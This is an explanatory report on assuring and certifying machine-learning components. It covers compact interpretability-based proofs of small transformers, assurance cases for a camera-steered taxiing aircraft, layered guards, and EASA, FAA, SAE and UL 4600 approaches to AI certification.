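A proof has to deal explicitly with the unexplained part of a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much an explanation helps with this. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, much simpler versions of the networks in language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

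The attention step gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one in the number. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, then 41 gets roughly 77% of the weight. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so 41 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one case in 7,000.

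To turn this into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They proved that each program's bound is correct for any weights. Running a program on a particular network completes the proof for that network, and they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

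| Proof | What it checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Partial understanding | Combinations of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Fuller understanding | Mostly pairs of numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof uses no understanding of the network. For the proof that uses partial understanding, Gross and colleagues relied on two facts: the network's calculation splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. This let them check simplified inputs containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, and draw conclusions about all the inputs made from those numbers. The proof became about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guaranteed fell by less than five percentage points. Using more of the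 mechanism made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true, and the shorter proofs rely on it more.

### Why unexplained noise weakens the bound

The attention weights consist of one large, regular pattern, which the explanation covers, and a remainder that looks like noise. The regular pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next largest component. An experimenter could reasonably ignore the remainder, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the remainder's effects could combine.

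Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each raise or lower the correct answer's score by 0.01. If their effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. If they all act in the same direction, the total is 1. When the correct answer leads by 0.5, a network with independent effects will almost always be right, but a proof that uses only the size of each effect cannot guarantee it.

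Gross and colleagues compare proof with ablation, the standard experiment in which researchers remove part of a model and measure the effect. When they removed the part of attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%, which is good evidence that the part is unimportant. But a proof that does not analyse that part must assume it takes whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

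The guaranteed accuracy therefore depends heavily on the method used to bound the noise. For one simplified treatment of the networks, a careful method guaranteed 63.3% accuracy, while a standard worst-case estimate guaranteed only 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from random guessing. The problem is worse in deeper networks, because each layer can amplify the errors from the one before. If every layer could double an unexplained error, 20 layers would multiply it by about a million.

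Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations, which is one reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising. Wu and colleagues (2024) returned to the algebraic task on which two analyses had disagreed, and found a more complete account of how the networks work. They used this account to construct a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations produced no useful guarantee.

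That is real progress, but only on networks small enough to check by brute force. Proofs about language models do not yet cover even all of GPT-2. Proofs about larger networks would need either explanations that leave much less unexplained or a way to prove that the unexplained effects mostly cancel.

Finding the largest number also has an exact definition, unlike honesty or "a pedestrian is ahead". A certifier with a complete explanation of a language model's circuits would therefore still have no theorem to prove about deception.

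## Combining the evidence in a certification argument

An applicant who wants to certify a hybrid system may have a proof about its control code, measured error rates for its network, simulations of the closed loop and records from a runtime monitor. Each supports a different claim, and none alone shows that the system is safe. The assurance case has to combine them into one argument, which can be flawed even if every piece of evidence is sound.

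*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument as the link between a claim and its evidence. The argument explains why the evidence, or a group of narrower claims, is enough to support the claim above it. For example, if the evidence is 3,000 taxi runs without an error and the claim is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the argument consists of the 3/p rule and the assumption that the testers chose the runs at random.

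### An assurance case for the taxiing aircraft

Suppose the camera-steered aircraft has a guard that uses GPS to stop it whenever it drifts more than 1 metre from the centreline. Its operating domain is dry, marked runways with good GPS reception, between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The top claim, with invented figures, is that within this domain the aircraft strays more than 1.5 metres from the line in at most one run in 100,000. The applicant could divide it as follows:

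| Sub-claim | Evidence that can carry it |
|---|---|
| A limit of 1.5 metres keeps the wheels on the pavement | Measurements of the aircraft and the runways |
| The steering code and the guard's code meet their specifications | Proof, review, and tests with structural coverage |
| The installed network matches the one that engineers evaluated | Comparison of the two on the same images |
| The network lets the aircraft drift more than 1 metre in at most 1 run in 1,000 | 3,000 runs without such a drift |
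| The guard misses at most 1 in 100 of those drifts | 300 such drifts, all detected |
| Once the guard triggers, the aircraft stops before drifting another half metre | Braking tests and a model of the aircraft's motion |
| The test runs resemble the runs the aircraft will make in service | Judgement, informed by weather and airport records |

If all the sub-claims hold, the failure rate is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. An applicant with 95% confidence in each rate can claim only 90% confidence that both are right, and therefore in the product, unless there is further evidence about how the two rates are related.

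Testing the guard's sub-claim takes many simulated runs. If the network causes a drift in at most 1 run in 1,000, collecting 300 drifts takes about 300,000 runs or more. Engineers could save time by steering the aircraft off the line on purpose, but they would then have to argue that the guard detects these drifts no more easily than the ones the network causes.

No test can show whether the test runs resemble future ones, so that sub-claim rests on judgement. It also limits every claim that depends on it. If one run in 1,000 takes place in a condition that the tests left out, such as a centreline half hidden by tyre marks, the evidence cannot support a claim that the failure rate is much below one in 1,000. The applicant should therefore state the assumption and plan to check it in service. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge the whole case in this way, looking for doubts that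 would overturn it.

An assurance case for a language-model agent is harder to keep valid than one in traditional engineering, where, as Lee and colleagues explain, the case largely settles once the design does. A company whose agent runs on another developer's model may not control when that model changes, and after a change its old test results are from a different version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can predict the hazards of a system built for one function, but the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on everything people might ask it to do.

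### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby, in a report revised in June 2025, distinguish two ways to treat the learned component in such a case. Under what they call the dependability perspective, engineers rely little on the component and surround it with guards that they can assure by conventional means, much as they have long done with bought-in software of uncertain quality. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers claim assurance for the component itself, based on how they trained, tested, analysed or restricted it.

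The two authors prefer to rely on guards, because they think nobody understands learned components well enough to be confident that they contain few faults. They also object that people who claim a system is trustworthy often don't assess realistically what harm it could do and how much confidence that potential harm demands. But they treat the two perspectives as ends of a range and conclude that a system needs both if its guard has to perceive the world.

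Their reason is that a guard needs both a model of how things move, such as how far a car travels while braking, and information about the vehicle's current surroundings. People can write down the model and check it. For a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system supplies the information, so the guard needs no learned part to perceive or act. A self-driving car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and engineers usually need a neural network to find them. Even if that guard's logic is perfect, its safety depends on a claim about learned perception.

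Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus with its own isolated track does not have to recognise other traffic. Otherwise, they can give the guard cruder sensors, such as a conventional radar that triggers emergency braking. Such a guard is easier to assure but protects against fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which current emergency braking did not help with sideways collisions at intersections.

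To keep hard braking rare, they recommend a ladder of protection, as in nuclear power stations. There, an operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a learned driving system would do the ordinary driving, a second learned system would focus on safety, and a conventional emergency system would come last. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system, which cannot classify objects, would brake hard when the car got close. The learned safety system could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution.

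In this design, the strong safety claim rests on the conventional system, and the argument only has to show that the learned safety system makes emergency braking rare. This works well for hazards that the conventional system can detect. For a side collision that its radar cannot detect, the case still depends on learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can yet assure such perception adequately.

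### When layers multiply

Applicants with several layers of protection may want to multiply their failure rates. If two layers each miss 1 danger in 1,000, the product is 1 in a million. The correct formula, however, is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If layers A and B each miss 1 in 1,000 dangers, they both miss 1 in a million only if B does as well on the dangers that A misses as on all the others. That is unlikely when some scenes are hard for both. Suppose 1% of dangers occur in hard scenes, where each layer misses 10% of them, and neither layer misses any elsewhere. Each layer then misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their mistakes within the hard scenes are independent, both miss 1% × 10% × 10% of dangers, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates. If both always miss the same dangers, the rate is 1 in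 1,000, the same as with one layer.

Engineers can collect cases that A misses and test how many of them B catches. The figures below apply when B catches every one of these cases and the applicant wants 95% confidence.

| Share of A's misses that B must catch | Misses needed | Dangers needed to produce them | Supported rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
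| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 million | 1 in a million |

The last row needs as many trials as testing the combined system directly, so having two layers saves no testing. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence but have no feasible way to validate it at the levels critical systems need. They call it simplistic to multiply two rates of 1 in 10,000 to get 1 in 100 million.

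They also doubt that collecting more data will make hard cases negligible. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian several yards. Test sets probably did not include that situation, and two perception systems trained on similar data might both misread it.

The taxiing aircraft's camera and GPS can be expected to fail separately for a better reason, which is physical: glare that blinds the camera does not affect a GPS signal. The applicant would still have to rule out shared causes such as a failed power supply.

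### What European aviation rules cover

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

EASA sorts applications by the role left to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The camera-steered aircraft would probably be Level 2 with a pilot supervising it and Level 3 without one.

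The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and systems trained by supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based methods, hybrid AI and generative AI for later. An agent built on a language model is therefore outside the proposal's present scope.

"Hybrid" has a narrower meaning here than in "hybrid system". Slides posted online by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, use "hybrid AI" for techniques that combine machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The taxiing aircraft combines a supervised network with an ordinary steering formula, so its handwritten code should not by itself put it outside the proposal.

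In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which contains technical guidance, not rules. The agency says this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, and calls it a "vector of exploration" (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still described the document as proposed in a paper it presented in September.

The rules were not final by then either. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A further proposal will apply the general requirements to individual fields. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list regulations on airworthiness, air operations, air traffic control and aerodromes among those to amend.

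Meanwhile, an applicant can ask EASA to agree special conditions for a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in items at levels A or B, the two most critical. An applicant also cannot assign a network a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. Within those limits, the applicant can claim that the network meets its performance requirements across a declared operating domain. EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its development data.

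### The joint standard and the US position

SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that would give applicants on both sides of the Atlantic a common method. The draft only goes up to level C, and the two organizations state that engineers cannot use it if the usual hazard assessment gives a higher level. It also covers air traffic equipment on the ground, but not information security or human factors.

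The work has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has moved from June to December 2026. After the standard is published, EUROCAE plans to produce a study by mid-2027 of what reinforcement learning would require. An applicant can use the standard to claim to have followed an agreed process only once it is published and the authorities accept it as a means of compliance.

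Rather than wait for the standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with each applicant on the necessary evidence through an "issue paper", a document that settles how a new kind of product can meet existing rules. Collins Aerospace described the design, operating domain, training data and test results of its network that recommends a cruising altitude. The resulting agreement covers this function under several equipment standards. Because the network is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, the agreement is a useful precedent for advisory tools but a weak one for a network that steers the aircraft.

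The FAA also wants requirements for the finished model and evidence that the model meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the agency has in mind, including the model's expected error, its behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For now, the agency plans to approve only models that stop learning before deployment.

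### Command filters under a military handbook

US military aircraft have separate airworthiness criteria, in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. Its authors did not foresee filters that replace a network's command with the nearest safe one. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined how an applicant could still satisfy the handbook with such a design. Their analysis changes the form of the argument:

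- Without a filter, engineers verify the controller and the vehicle, and conclude that the aircraft is safe.
- With a filter, they verify the filter and a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle, and draw the same conclusion.

The team reviewed two sections of the handbook and found only two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function, which they judged an assurance argument about the filter could satisfy. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument only partly satisfies this criterion, because the filter prevents only the hazards written into its constraints. For example, a filter that keeps a drone inside its permitted airspace is not evidence that the drone will avoid collisions there.

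Rowanhill and colleagues also list the evidence an applicant would need to show that the filter's constraints are right. This evidence includes an authority's approval of each constraint, models of the vehicle checked against more detailed simulations, limits for outside disturbances, and expert review of the mathematics. Much of it again relies on human judgement, but experts would be judging documents they can read instead of network weights. The analysis concerns an abstract design, so a real applicant would still have to produce this evidence and persuade an airworthiness authority to accept it.

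### Checking the case on the road

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products including driverless cars, puts more weight on what happens after approval. Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and it uses assurance arguments. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the assurance case are still true.

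One example is a car that must not hit pedestrians and should keep one metre away from them. If one car repeatedly comes closer than a metre, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case may be wrong. Engineers can discover these problems before anyone gets hurt, because cars come too close far more often than they hit people.

The same method would help with the taxiing aircraft. Its assurance case allows a drift of more than 1 metre in one run in 1,000, so the guard should trigger at most about ten times in 10,000 runs. If it triggers 50 times, the claim about the network is almost certainly false in service, even if no aircraft has drifted past 1.5 metres. Counting triggers tests the judgement that future runs will resemble past ones, but only after the aircraft has entered service. The count also leaves out any drift that the guard fails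 to detect.

### Certifying a black box

Regulators and some applicants disagree about whether anyone needs to understand the network. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-aircraft company Xwing, argue that certifiers should treat it as a black box and judge only its performance, much as they qualify hardware. They say that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for certifiers to study each one, and that allowing only interpretable models would give up some of the safety that better models could provide. They think explanations may help developers find faults but are "unnecessary for the certification argument".

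The method requires the applicant to list the conditions the system will meet and how often each will occur. A program then chooses simulated cases, focusing on those that reveal the most about where the network fails, and fits a simpler statistical model to the results. The applicant uses that model to estimate the failure rate over the whole operating domain. A separate team keeps a set of real images for the final test, so developers cannot tune the network to them.

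The paper applies this to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. After 33 rounds of choosing and running cases, the estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000. The team had stopped early to show what an applicant could do after a poor result. One option was to switch the network on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it could meet the permitted rate.

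The black-box argument is right that nobody can derive a failure rate for such a network from an explanation of how it works, so the number has to come from tests. But by the 3/p rule, direct evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 approaches without a failure, and the reserved images came from nine flights. The estimate therefore depends on the simulator, the statistical model and the list of conditions. The worked example varied only the aircraft's distance and angle of descent, which would not reveal a failure caused by, say, a shadow crossing the runway at noon. Durand and colleagues propose checking the simulator with real flights and describe adding further conditions, but somebody has to identify those conditions first.

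EASA asks that developers and certifiers get enough technical information to trace and justify the model's behaviour, and that users get enough to interpret its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the answer, as one possible method. Users' need for explanations is clearest with advisory tools, because people read their output, whereas a runway detector may send coordinates only to other software. Ryan describes a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, with software meant to make its reasoning traceable. A pilot who can see which data led to a recommendation has a better chance of noticing that some of the data is out of date.

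The disagreement is smaller than it first seems. In its early guidance, EASA accepted that applicants might not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, and might have to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA still expects extra safety measures where full insight isn't possible. The FAA, in its roadmap, asks that people be able to understand *or* oversee an AI system's decisions. Durand and colleagues add conventional checks around the detector and acknowledge that EASA considers a failure rate necessary but not sufficient.

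Black-box evidence and explanations support different claims. With black-box evidence, an applicant could claim that the detector misses the runway in no more than 1 approach in 10,000, provided that the simulator is accurate and the listed conditions occur as often as expected. Explanations alone could not support a failure rate, but the applicant could use them to claim that engineers can investigate errors and that pilots can judge when to disregard the output. Explanations are most useful for the sub-claim that rests on judgement. For example, when Fremont and colleagues traced the taxiing errors to the aircraft's shadow, engineers learned that the time of day belonged on the list of conditions, although that explanation came from tests, not from inside the network.
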